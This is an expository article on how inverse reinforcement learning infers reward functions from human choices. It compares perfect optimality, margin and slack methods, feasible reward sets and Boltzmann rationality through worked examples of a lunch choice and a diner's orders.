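# How value learning models human choice: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and systematic error

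## How a reward is inferred from choices

Value learning is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what the person does. It starts with a record of choices, such as the routes a driver takes, the dishes a diner orders or the answers a reader marks as better. From these it infers a reward function, which gives each outcome or step a number for how much the person wants it. Engineers can then build a machine that acts to make that number large. The usual reason for starting from behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024) give in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that for many complex tasks it is very hard to write by hand a reward function that reliably produces the behaviour its designers want.

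The same choices can be consistent with different preferences. Suppose a person chooses between options A and B ten times, picking A eight times and B twice. The person may mildly prefer A, may be indifferent and have picked A more often by chance, or may prefer B but pick A out of habit. To infer a reward function from these choices, an observer has to assume something about how preferences lead to choices and how people err. That assumption is the decision model (papers also call it a planner, a behavioural model or a decision function).

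### From revealed preference to inverse planning

Economists worked on this problem long before computer scientists did. Paul Samuelson introduced the theory of revealed preference in 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains its core idea, that a shopper who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that a shopper who has revealed a preference for x over y never reveal one for y over x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this requirement to longer chains, ruling out cycles in which she reveals a preference for x over y, y over z and z over x. Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that the economist can observe the shopper's entire demand function. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and gave the exact conditions under which a finite list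 of prices and purchases fits some utility function, the economist's counterpart of a reward function.

If each of the ten choices between A and B reveals a strict preference, the person violates the weak axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences (revised 2022) describes a more lenient rule, under which an option is at least as good as any option it was ever chosen over. Under that rule, A and B are equally good. Neither rule uses the fact that the person chose A eight times and B only twice.

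Stuart Russell brought the question into computer science in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The problem is to determine the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented algorithms for tasks with many steps, where an action now changes what is possible later, and assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Even under that assumption, a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem the paper called degeneracy. Ng and Russell addressed it with a heuristic that chooses the reward function that separates the observed behaviour most widely from its alternatives.

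Cognitive scientists arrived at much the same mathematics while trying to explain how people infer one another's goals and beliefs from their actions. In the account that Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum named inverse planning (2007 and 2009), an observer assumes that the other person plans rationally and uses that assumption to work backwards from the person's actions to their goal.

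### A lunch break as a decision problem

IRL usually describes the person's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of a sequential task that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount factor. Suppose an office worker can eat lunch in the canteen next door or walk across a park to a café, which has a free table on three days out of four. The states are the office, the canteen, the café with a free table and the café when it is full. The actions are the moves available in each state. The transition probabilities are the chances that an action leads to each possible next state, so walking to the café leads to a free table with probability 0.75 and to a full room with probability 0.25.

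Suppose the worker's reward function gives 3 to a canteen meal, 6 to a meal at a café table, 2 to a sandwich at the café counter and −1 to each walk across the park. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how patient the worker is. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. Let γ be 0.9.

The Q-value of an action is the expected total reward, discounted in this way, of taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. Going to the canteen brings a meal one step later, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The Q-value of setting out for the café depends on what the worker would do if it were full. Walking back to the canteen would then be worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, less than the 2 for a sandwich, so the sandwich is the better choice. Setting out for the café therefore has a Q-value of −1 + 0.9 × (0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2) = 3.5,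 and a worker who chooses optimally crosses the park. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and so fully describes the worker's behaviour.

An observer who sees the worker cross the park has to work backwards through this computation to infer the worker's tastes, but the choice also depends on how often the café is full and how patient the worker is. If the café were full on half of all days, the walk would be worth 2.6 and the same worker would stay in the canteen. An impatient worker with γ = 0.4 would also stay, since the café would then be worth 1.0 and the canteen 1.2. In either case, an observer who was wrong about the chance of a free table or the worker's patience could conclude that the worker dislikes the café.

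The choice between A and B is a much smaller MDP, with one situation and one step. Nothing follows the choice, so each option's Q-value equals its reward, and the decision model is the only thing an observer can get wrong.

### Bayes' rule for rewards

If many reward functions fit the same behaviour, it makes sense to spread probability over them instead of choosing one, as Ramachandran and Amir proposed in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). Their example is a small Markov decision process (MDP) in which the expert (the usual word for the person observed) keeps returning to one state, from which chance may keep the expert there or lead to either of two others. A high reward at that state would explain the behaviour, but so would a high reward at one of the states it leads to.

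Their method is Bayes' rule. Write R for a candidate reward function and D for the observed behaviour. Then

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × P(D | R)

The left side is the posterior, the belief in R after seeing the behaviour. P(R) is the prior, the belief in R beforehand. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward function R would behave this way, and only a decision model can supply it. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so one computes the right side for every candidate R and rescales the results to sum to 1.

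What can be inferred from a choice depends on both the prior and the likelihood, which comes from the decision model. Suppose there are two candidates, "likes A better" and "likes B better", each with prior probability 0.5, and the person picks A. Under a decision model in which people take the option they like better nine times out of ten, the posterior for "likes A better" is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Under a model in which habit leads people to A nine times out of ten whatever they like, both candidates predict the choice equally well, so the posterior stays at 0.5. If the prior on "likes A better" were only 0.3, the first model would give a posterior of about 0.79.

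For longer records Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions. The expert is trying to maximise total reward, and is not, say, exploring the environment to learn about it. The expert's policy also stays the same over time and does not depend on what happened earlier. Given the second assumption, the observations are independent once R is fixed, and their probabilities multiply. The likelihood of the ten choices, in the order in which they came, is then

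P(D | R) = p⁸ × (1 − p)²

where p is the probability that the decision model gives to picking A under the reward function R. Everything in dispute between decision models is packed into p. Ramachandran and Amir themselves let it grow exponentially with an option's Q-value, the assumption that goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality.

The prior can encode knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, one concentrated near zero for tasks in which most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at the high and low ends for tasks with a few goals and many unimportant steps. With enough informative data, the prior usually has little effect on the inferred reward, but the decision model still matters because the observer uses it to interpret every observation.

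The posterior mean is the single estimate of the reward function with the smallest expected squared error. It can also be used to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the policy that is optimal for the mean reward function has the smallest expected loss over the posterior, because the value of any fixed policy is linear in the rewards. But averaging hides uncertainty. If there is a 50% chance that A is better by 1 and a 50% chance that B is, their mean rewards are equal, just as they would be for a person known to be indifferent between them.

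Later work has kept this scheme. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Arora and Doshi, treats Bayesian updating as an important class of IRL methods and describes an extension in which the learner asks for demonstrations in the states where the posterior leaves the expert's behaviour most uncertain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a prior over rewards with a model that links the expert's policy to the reward. It notes that the environment's transition probabilities cancel because they appear in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' rule. In the same paper, the learner chooses the starting points of new demonstrations to reduce its uncertainty, and it can judge a policy by a risk-averse criterion as well as by the average. Well-chosen demonstrations reduce the amount of data needed, but the uncertainty they reduce is measured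 using the assumed decision model. If that model is wrong, the posterior can concentrate on the wrong reward.

### Imitating a person and learning what the person wants

How much a wrong reward matters depends on its use. In imitation, the aim is a system that behaves as the person does, so a false reward is good enough if it reproduces the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), consider tasks such as driving, where a good driver balances many considerations and would struggle to state the trade-offs. Their algorithm may never recover the driver's reward function, yet the policy it produces performs nearly as well as the driver by the driver's own standard. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), likewise look for a utility function whose resulting behaviour closely mimics the demonstrations.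 Accuracy matters more when the environment changes. Ramachandran and Amir favour learning a reward over copying actions because one can use the reward to compute a new policy for a new environment. A reward that fitted the original behaviour only by accident may then give a bad policy.

The other use is to find out what the person wants in order to serve it. Suppose the ten choices were a diner's orders between two dishes, A and B. A system that imitates the diner orders A about eight times in ten, whether the diner likes A or likes B and orders A from habit. A system that orders for the diner should choose A every day in the first case and B every day in the second. So the inferred reward has to be right exactly where the person errs, because that is where the system could improve on the person's choice.

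Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) contrasts imitation, which can at best match human performance, with "ambitious" value learning, which aims at a utility function that a more capable system could optimise to do better for people than they would do for themselves. The ambitious project needs a good model of human mistakes. A commenter on the post suggested avoiding this requirement by first learning how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, then learning the values from the lives they would prefer. Shah replied that the suggestion contains its own mistake model, which assumes that people may be wrong about anything except how they want their lives to go. That assumption could also be false. People say that they want freedom from manipulation, but some might have been better off had they let an AI system argue with them about what they care about.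 Shah's reply seems right, because trusting what people say over what they do is still an assumption about where they err.

An older objection is that nothing lies behind the choices for an observer to be right or wrong about. In economics, behaviourists take a preference to be only a summary of a pattern of choice, while mentalists take it to be a state of mind that helps to produce the choice. On the strict behaviourist view, it means little to say that someone prefers B but picks A from habit. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the mentalist side and argue that it fits the best scientific practice, which treats preferences as real, as physicists treat electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a further argument for mentalism, that people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as winning a particular lottery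 prize. A system that only imitates a person's choices doesn't need to settle this dispute, but one meant to correct the person's mistakes needs some version of the view that what people want can differ from what they choose.

For those who doubt that people have a true utility function, Shah suggests ranking every possible course of action, taking the best, and treating any utility function that makes it optimal as the target. Another commenter replied that "best" is itself a value judgement, which nobody knows how to turn into a test. Shah's proposal does provide a target for anyone who accepts the ranking, but no way to measure how far an inferred reward is from that target.

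### Random and systematic error

Random errors, such as misreading a menu, move a person's choices away from the best option in no predictable direction. A systematic error is a deviation from optimal choice that recurs in a predictable direction, so more data does not average it out. The example could be extended to ten thousand choices, with A still picked eighty per cent of the time. If the person's only errors are random slips, equally likely whichever option is better, they must prefer A, because luck cannot explain the gap over so many choices and slips alone would not put the worse option so far ahead. If a habit may also be pulling them towards A, the extra choices give a more precise estimate of how often they pick A but do not establish whether they prefer it.

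Skalse and Abate point to two well-studied patterns of systematic error. Most IRL work assumes that people discount the future by the same factor γ at every step, but a large body of behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Most of it also assumes that people care only about the average outcome of a gamble, though they are often sensitive to the risk itself. Skalse and Abate think a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. They conclude that there will always be some misspecification, a difference between the assumed decision model and the process that produced the behaviour.

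The models in common use are much simpler than that. According to Skalse and Abate, most IRL algorithms assume that the person is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly. None of the three has a term for habit, so an observer who adopts one of them rules out the third reading of the ten choices, that the person prefers B but habitually picks A, before looking at the data.

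## Perfect optimality

The simplest decision model assumes that people never err. In every state they take an action whose Q-value is at least as high as that of any other action open to them. If π(s) is the action a person takes in state s, then

Q(s, π(s)) ≥ Q(s, a) for every action a

The office worker in the lunch example crosses the park because 3.5 is more than 2.7. The size of the gap makes no difference, so the worker would cross just as reliably if the values were 2.71 and 2.7. When two actions tie, the model allows either but doesn't specify how likely each is.

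### The condition on rewards

An observer has to run this rule backwards and find the reward functions that make the observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell characterised all of them in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. For a task with finitely many states, label the actions so that the observed action is number 1 in every state. Write R for the list of rewards, one for each state, P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under the observed action, and Pₐ for the table under some other action a. In the notation of The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), the behaviour is optimal exactly when

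(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

where I is the identity matrix and the inequality has to hold in each state separately.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R in the formula is a list of values, V, which gives the total discounted reward of starting in each state and acting as observed. It solves the equation V = R + γP₁V, in which a state's value is its own reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Multiplying V by P₁ gives the expected value of the next state after the observed action, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the same for the alternative. So the condition requires that, in every state, the observed action leads on average to a next state at least as good as any other action would. The reward of the present state drops out because the person collects it whatever they do next. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows this step in deriving the condition.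 Checking one change of action at a time is enough, since a policy that no single change can improve is optimal.

The lunch example gives a small version of the condition. Suppose the observer has watched the worker cross the park every day, sit down when there is a free table and eat a sandwich at the counter when there is none. Let c, t and s be the rewards of a canteen meal, a table meal and a sandwich, and let w be the cost of a walk. The worker's behaviour is optimal if

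−w + 0.9 × (0.75t + 0.25s) ≥ 0.9c

t ≥ −w + 0.9c

s ≥ −w + 0.9c

The first line means that crossing the park is at least as good as the canteen. The other two mean that staying at the café is at least as good as walking back. The worker's actual rewards (c = 3, t = 6, s = 2, w = 1) satisfy all three, but so do the rewards of someone who detests the canteen (c = −10) and cares about nothing else. The inequalities do rule out a worker who enjoys only the walk, because that worker would have left the full café and walked back.

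Setting all four numbers to zero also satisfies every line. If all rewards are zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward is a solution to every such problem, according to The Gradient. A reward that is the same for every action in every state is equally uninformative. Watching for longer does not help, because the observer already knows every action the worker takes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

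### One order of B

In the ten choices between A and B, each option's Q-value is its reward. Every choice of A therefore requires R(A) ≥ R(B), and every choice of B requires R(B) ≥ R(A). If the record contains at least one of each, the rewards must be equal, whether the split is eight to two, five to five or 9,999 to one. A diner who mildly prefers A but misread the menu twice is therefore judged indifferent, and a system that relied on this result would switch the diner to B permanently to save a penny.

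Under perfect optimality, Bayesian inference excludes any reward function that makes even one observed choice the worse option, because its likelihood is zero. If a person has chosen both A and B at least once and the prior covers only "likes A better" and "likes B better", both have zero likelihood and the posterior is undefined. If the prior also allows exact indifference, with ties broken by a fair coin, indifference gets all the posterior probability. This holds even if the person chose one option 9,999 times and the other once, which a fair coin would almost never produce, because the model rules out better explanations, such as a single mistake.

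Assuming perfect optimality can cause wider errors in longer tasks. If someone has at some time tried every action in every state, whether by accident or out of curiosity, the model implies that they find all actions equally good in each state. A reward of zero everywhere then fits their behavior perfectly.

The model infers too much from slips, but it can also infer too little when people make none. With the other rewards as before, the worker crosses the park and stays there for any value of c up to about 3.33. Someone who would almost as soon eat in the canteen (c = 3) therefore behaves exactly like a colleague who finds its food revolting (c = −5). If the café becomes busier and has a free table only half the time, the first worker stays in the canteen but the colleague still crosses the park. An observer who had guessed the wrong one of these two values from a worker's earlier behaviour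 would then mispredict where that worker goes for lunch.

One remedy is to observe the same person in several tasks. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a system that acts for a human in a sequence of tasks and receives a demonstration each time it surprises the human by choosing worse than the human would have. The busy café in the lunch example is such a second task. Mistakes could also help. If the worker sometimes ate in the canteen by mistake, and did so less often the more they disliked it, how often they made the mistake would be a measure of their dislike. Experiments have found that irrational behaviour can be more informative than optimal behaviour.

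### Choosing by the widest margin

Ng and Russell chose among the many solutions by adding preferences of their own. Among the rewards that make the behaviour optimal, they picked one that maximises the difference in value between the observed action and the next best, summed over the states. Doubling every reward doubles this difference, so it would grow without limit if nothing restrained the rewards. Course slides from Brown University (2024) list two restraints, a cap on the size of any reward and a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. The penalty leaves most states with a reward of zero. The problem is linear, so standard linear programming solves it quickly.

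The procedure discards the all-zero reward in most cases, but the rewards it returns don't reflect how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose a diner chooses dish A over dish B ten times out of ten, and rewards must lie between −1 and 1. If λ is below 1, the procedure returns R(A) = 1 and R(B) = −1, the largest gap the bounds allow. If λ is above 1, it returns zero for both. The diner's choices determine which dish ranks higher, but the size of the gap depends only on the λ and bounds the engineer sets.

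Abbeel and Ng used a margin for a different purpose. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as whether a car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the total amounts of each feature it is expected to produce, with later amounts discounted. The policy's value is w·μ, where w is the unknown list of weights. Two policies with the same μ have the same value whatever the weights are, so a system that matches the expert's μ does as well as the expert even if it doesn't recover the true reward.

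The algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin larger than a chosen tolerance ε. Abbeel and Ng prove that it always stops, and that the number of demonstrations it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states.

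For the diner who picked A eight times, the algorithm's first estimate of the reward depends on the policy it starts from. The features are "eats A" and "eats B", and the diner's expectations are 0.8 and 0.2. One possible starting policy is always to order A. The diner eats more B than this policy does, so the weights that give the widest margin favour B, and the best policy for those weights is always to order B. The diner's record lies between the two policies, so no weights make the diner better than both, and the algorithm stops. Mixing the two policies in the proportions 0.8 and 0.2 matches the diner's expectations. If the algorithm had started from always ordering B, its first estimate would have favoured A.

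So the rewards found along the way can be arbitrary. Abbeel and Ng also do not require the expert to be optimal, only to be "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise some reward. They guarantee only the expert's own level of performance, so the guarantee holds even when the expert makes mistakes. That is enough to imitate the diner but not to correct the diner's mistakes.

### Allowing demonstrations to fall short

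A second repair still searches for a reward but relaxes the requirement that the behaviour be optimal. Ng and Russell did something similar for very large state spaces, where they penalised violations of the optimality condition in case no reward of the assumed form could satisfy it. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) uses the idea in a method for mobile robots. The method learns a cost (a reward with its sign reversed) for each feature of the terrain, so that a planner looking for the lowest-cost route reproduces the teacher's route. *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues, 2006) explains that the teacher's route must have a lower cost than every other route by a margin that grows with the loss, a measure of how bad it would be to predict the other route instead.

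Real demonstrations will not always manage this, so each one gets a slack term, ζ, the amount by which it may miss. In the form that Ratliff (2007) gives for a closely related problem, the constraint for demonstration i is

score of demonstration i + ζᵢ ≥ score of y + loss of y, for every alternative y

and the method minimises the average slack plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², on large weights.

Let d be R(A) − R(B), and let the loss for predicting the wrong dish be 1. For any d between −1 and 1, an order of A needs slack of 1 − d and an order of B needs 1 + d. The average slack over the ten orders is 0.8(1 − d) + 0.2(1 + d) = 1 − 0.6d, which falls as d rises. Beyond d = 1, the orders of A need no slack, but the slack for the orders of B keeps growing. With a small λ, the method therefore gives d = 1. It infers that the diner prefers A, which is more sensible than inferring indifference if the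 two orders of B were slips.

With a small enough λ, the method would also give d = 1 for a diner who chose A six times, or all ten times. A larger λ makes the answer depend on the proportions, but then the engineer's choice of λ sets the scale. For the diner who chose A eight times, the method treats the two orders of B as the mistakes. If that diner prefers B and orders A from habit, the eight orders of A are the mistakes, and slack cannot represent this because it assumes that errors are the minority of choices.

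### Keeping every compatible reward

Methods that use margins or slack return a single reward, chosen partly by rules unrelated to the person. Starting in 2021, Alberto Maria Metelli and co-workers developed methods that instead return the whole feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour fits the decision model. For perfect optimality, Ng and Russell's condition describes this set. The three lunch inequalities are an example, and for the diner the set contains every reward that makes A and B equal.

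A system that has to act must still use the set of rewards somehow. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three groups. Some pick an arbitrary reward from the set, which often fails when the environment changes. Others choose the policy with the best worst-case result over the set. This can be too cautious, is generally hard to compute, and requires an arbitrary limit on the size of rewards because the set is unbounded. A third group averages over the set, weighting the rewards by a prior.

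Lazzati and Metelli show that the obvious prior, which gives equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, favours some policies before any data arrive. Suppose, for example, that a person can eat at restaurant X or walk to a street with restaurants Y and Z, with no discounting. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same range, each restaurant is the best with probability one third, so walking is optimal with probability two thirds. Lazzati and Metelli instead use priors that treat all the policies an expert might show as equally likely. They then derive a formula for the centroid, or average reward, of the bounded part of the set and plan with that. It is debatable whether these priors are more neutral. People may well walk more often to streets with more restaurants, and a prior that excludes this tendency also rests on an assumption about people.

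### Declaring how far from optimal people are

The feasible set of a slightly careless diner is still the set of indifferent rewards, because one order of B is enough to produce it. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove this brittleness by attaching to each demonstrator a number, ε, that bounds how much reward the demonstrator loses by not acting optimally. A reward function stays in the set if

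best achievable return − demonstrator's return ≤ ε

for every demonstrator, each with their own ε. The returns are discounted averages, and the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, so that ε has a fixed scale. With ε = 0 the condition is perfect optimality again.

For the diner, the return is 0.8R(A) + 0.2R(B). If A is better, the diner loses 0.2 times the difference between the rewards, and if B is better, 0.8 times the difference. A declared bound of ε = 0.1 on this loss therefore allows every reward function in which A is better by at most 0.5 or B is better by at most 0.125. The mild preference for A is a candidate again, and so is the habit, but only if B is just a little better.

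Each further demonstrator adds a constraint, so the set never grows. Kim and colleagues prove that it shrinks exactly when some reward still in the set would make the new demonstrator's loss greater than that demonstrator's declared ε. A second diner with the same tastes who orders B eight times in ten, also with ε = 0.1, would cut the range to a difference of at most 0.125 in either direction.

They also prove two results about how close the set comes to the one an optimal demonstrator would have given. They measure the distance by the most that the truly optimal policy could lose under any reward left in the set. The first result bounds this distance by how far some blend of the demonstrators is from optimal behaviour, plus the same blend of their declared losses. The second can hold even when no demonstrator is near optimal. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's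 constraint excludes that reward and their declared ε is almost exactly the loss they would suffer under some correct reward. A valid but loose ε does not meet this requirement.

The experiments used simulated demonstrators with gaps in their knowledge. On a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, each demonstrator knew one shortcut and otherwise moved as if there were none. Under the reward that the method inferred, the optimal policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum-entropy method, which assumes that choices are noisy and fits one reward to the pooled behaviour, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. The second test trained a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic problems with five demonstrators who could each use one of five tools. The trained model ranked a correct answer above a nearly correct one 70% of the time on average, compared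 with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. A proposition in the paper shows that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can stay wrong by a fixed amount on specially built examples, however small the first bound is.

These results are good when the demonstrators' errors do not overlap. Every shortcut and every tool had one demonstrator who knew it, so the others' ignorance did no harm. If all the diners in a town order A from habit, their choices constrain the reward in largely the same way, and adding more diners rules out almost no further reward functions. The framework also assumes that all the demonstrators share one true reward, so a real difference in taste would count as somebody's error.

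Kim and colleagues call their approach model-free because it assumes no probabilities of error, but a declared bound ε is still a decision model, though a far less detailed one than a full account of how people err. The guarantees hold only if no declared bound excludes a correct reward, and knowing how much a person loses by their choices requires already knowing a good deal about what they want. Where the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while watching validation performance. They list a more principled way of setting the bounds as future work.

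### When the assumption is fair

Gleave and Toyer (2022) consider IRL well suited to tasks that people can easily perform, and the assumption of optimality is close to true for those tasks. Fitting a peg into a hole, for example, is easy to demonstrate but, they say, awkward to describe with a reward function. The assumption is also reasonable for trained experts who repeat a task often and soon see the results, such as a driver keeping to a lane or an office worker who has been to the café a hundred times and knows the odds of getting a table.

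Perfect optimality is a poor assumption when people lack skill, time or information. Kim and colleagues mention robot operators of varying proficiency and the human raters of language models. The assumption is even worse when people act from habit or make other systematic errors, which practice may strengthen. Skalse and Abate prove that inference based on optimality tolerates no misspecification.

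Even when a person chooses optimally, the observer still has to describe the task correctly. Suppose a worker crosses the park to meet a friend and eats a sandwich while they talk. The choice may be optimal given what the worker wants, but an observer whose model leaves out the friend will conclude that the worker went for the food.

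## Boltzmann rationality

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes but assumes that people make expensive ones less often than cheap ones. It gives the probability that a person in state s takes action a as

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, b))

where the sum runs over every action b open to the person. The rationality coefficient, β, measures how strongly choices follow value. If β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best action, so perfect optimality is the limit of very large β. The formula has the same form as Boltzmann's distribution in physics, where β is the inverse of a temperature. Economists know it as the logit model and computer scientists as softmax.

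For two actions, dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum and leaves

ln(P(a) / P(b)) = β × (Q(a) − Q(b))

The left side is the log-odds, which is proportional to the difference in value. In the lunch example, crossing the park has a Q-value of 3.5 and the canteen 2.7. With β = 1 the office worker crosses on 69% of days, and with β = 5 on 98%. If the values were 2.71 and 2.7, the worker with β = 1 would cross barely more than half the time. An observer can therefore use the frequency of mistakes to tell apart the two workers who behaved identically under perfect optimality. At β = 1, the one who quite likes the canteen (c = 3) chooses it over the walk on 31% of days, and the one who finds its food revolting (c = −5) does so about once in 3,000 days.

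The ten choices between A and B now yield a definite estimate. Their likelihood, p⁸ × (1 − p)², is highest at p = 0.8, where the log-odds are ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The best estimate of R(A) − R(B) is therefore 1.39 if β is 1, and 0.69 if β is 2. Other differences remain possible, but indifference makes these choices about seven times less likely than the best estimate does, and an equally strong preference for B makes them 4,096 times less likely. For a diner who orders A 9,999 times and B once, the estimated log-odds are 9.2 in favour of A, whereas perfect optimality implied indifference.

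For any positive β, however, the model assigns a higher reward to the option that a person picks more often. If the diner prefers B but usually orders A out of habit, the estimated difference in reward has the wrong sign.

### Reward scale and β

In the formula, β and the rewards appear only as a product, so an observer cannot tell someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with weak preferences who chooses carefully. For example, a diner with a reward difference of 1.39 and β = 1 chooses A with the same probability as a diner with a difference of 0.69 and β = 2, and observing more choices would not tell them apart. The same is true in longer tasks, because doubling every reward doubles every Q-value.

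This often does no harm when a system serves one person, because multiplying all the rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. It matters when the system must weigh the rewards against something else. Suppose two diners share one dish, and the second picks B seven times in ten. If both have β = 1, the first diner's preference for A (1.39) outweighs the second's for B (0.85), so the shared dish should be A. If the second diner is more careless, with β = 0.5, the same choices imply a reward difference of 1.69, and the shared dish should be B.

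A prior can also fix the scale. If every reward lies between −1 and 1, two rewards can differ by at most 2, and the best fit to the ten choices requires a β of at least 0.69. But the engineer chooses these bounds, so the resulting β depends on that choice.

### Where the formula comes from

The exponential looks arbitrary, yet several separate arguments lead to it. They don't all mean the same thing by a mistake.

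In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that the ratio of two options' probabilities stays the same whatever else is on offer. Suppose a diner picks dish A four times as often as dish B. A third dish, C, then joins the menu, and the diner picks it five times as often as B. Setting B's strength to 1 makes A's 4 and C's 5. The axiom keeps A four times as likely as B, so the three probabilities must be 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In general, an option's probability is its strength divided by the total strength of the menu. Since strengths are positive, we can write each as exp(βR), which gives the Boltzmann formula.

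Inferring reward from strength requires an extra assumption. Luce's axiom concerns only choice frequencies, and a diner whose strengths come from habit satisfies it equally well. The formula exactly satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives in Luce's sense, because the denominator cancels from the ratio of any two choice probabilities, although Cundy and Filan (2018) write in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the model violates the principle. People do violate it, for example when a new option nearly duplicates an old one.

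The economist Daniel McFadden put the randomness in the utilities rather than in the choice. In his model a person's utility for an option is U = R + ε, and the person always picks the option with the highest U. The random terms ε are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, for which the probability that ε is at most x is exp(−exp(−βx)). The choice probabilities can be found by replacing each U with T = exp(−βU), so that the largest U becomes the smallest T. With Gumbel noise, T follows an exponential distribution with rate exp(βR). The probability that a given option has the smallest T is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the Boltzmann formula again. The standard deviation of ε is about 1.28/β, so a larger β means less noise.

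In McFadden's model, the diner makes no mistakes. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP need not be random. Econometricians explain choices that look random by assuming that the person takes into account something the observer does not see, such as the weather or a passing craving. Under this assumption, B was the better dish on the two days when the diner ordered it.

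So the same formula, fitted to the same ten choices, can support opposite advice, because the choices do not show whether the orders of B were slips or real cravings. With β = 1 and a difference of 1.39, a system that always serves A improves on the diner's own choices by 0.2 × 1.39 = 0.28 per meal on average if the orders of B were slips. If they reflected real cravings, always serving A leaves the diner worse off by ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22 per meal on average, and the system should leave the choice to the diner or ask.

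Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula from how little the observer knows. They begin with Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, which means that they settle for an option that is good enough. They represent this as an expected reward that falls short of the best available by a fixed amount, ε (a different quantity from McFadden's noise). Many distributions over the options meet that condition, and they choose the one with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so as to assume nothing further. Setting the derivative of

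−Σ p(a) ln p(a) + β(Σ p(a)R(a) − target) + λ(Σ p(a) − 1)

to zero gives ln p(a) = βR(a) + a constant, and hence the Boltzmann formula. Here β is the multiplier on the reward condition, and λ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

With two options, the average shortfall alone determines the probabilities, so maximizing entropy is needed to pick out a distribution only when there are three or more. Suppose the rewards are 2, 1 and 0 and the person falls short of the best reward by 0.5 on average. They could be choosing evenly between the best two options, or choosing the best three times in four and the worst otherwise. Of the distributions with this shortfall, the one with the greatest entropy has probabilities of about 0.62, 0.27 and 0.12, which corresponds to β = 0.83. A smaller shortfall gives a larger β. β is zero when the person does only as well as random choice, and negative when they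 do worse.

Jeon and colleagues' conclusion that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent seems too strong. Simon's satisficer chooses an option above a threshold, whereas a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes chooses the worst option available. The equivalence also holds only for one choice at a time. With β fixed at 1, a person choosing between two options falls short of the higher reward by 0.28 on average when the rewards differ by 1.39, and by less than 0.01 when they differ by 8. Modelling a person whose average shortfall was always the same would require a different β for each choice, but most applications keep β constant.

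Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun (2013) treat β as a budget for deliberation. In Cundy and Filan's summary of their work, a person begins with some probabilities of acting one way or another and spends energy to change them in favour of better actions. The best use of a limited budget leads to

P(a) ∝ P₀(a) × exp(βR(a))

where P₀ holds the starting probabilities. Someone with no budget acts on P₀ alone, and someone with a large one finds the best action. The ordinary Boltzmann formula is the case in which the person starts out indifferent between the actions.

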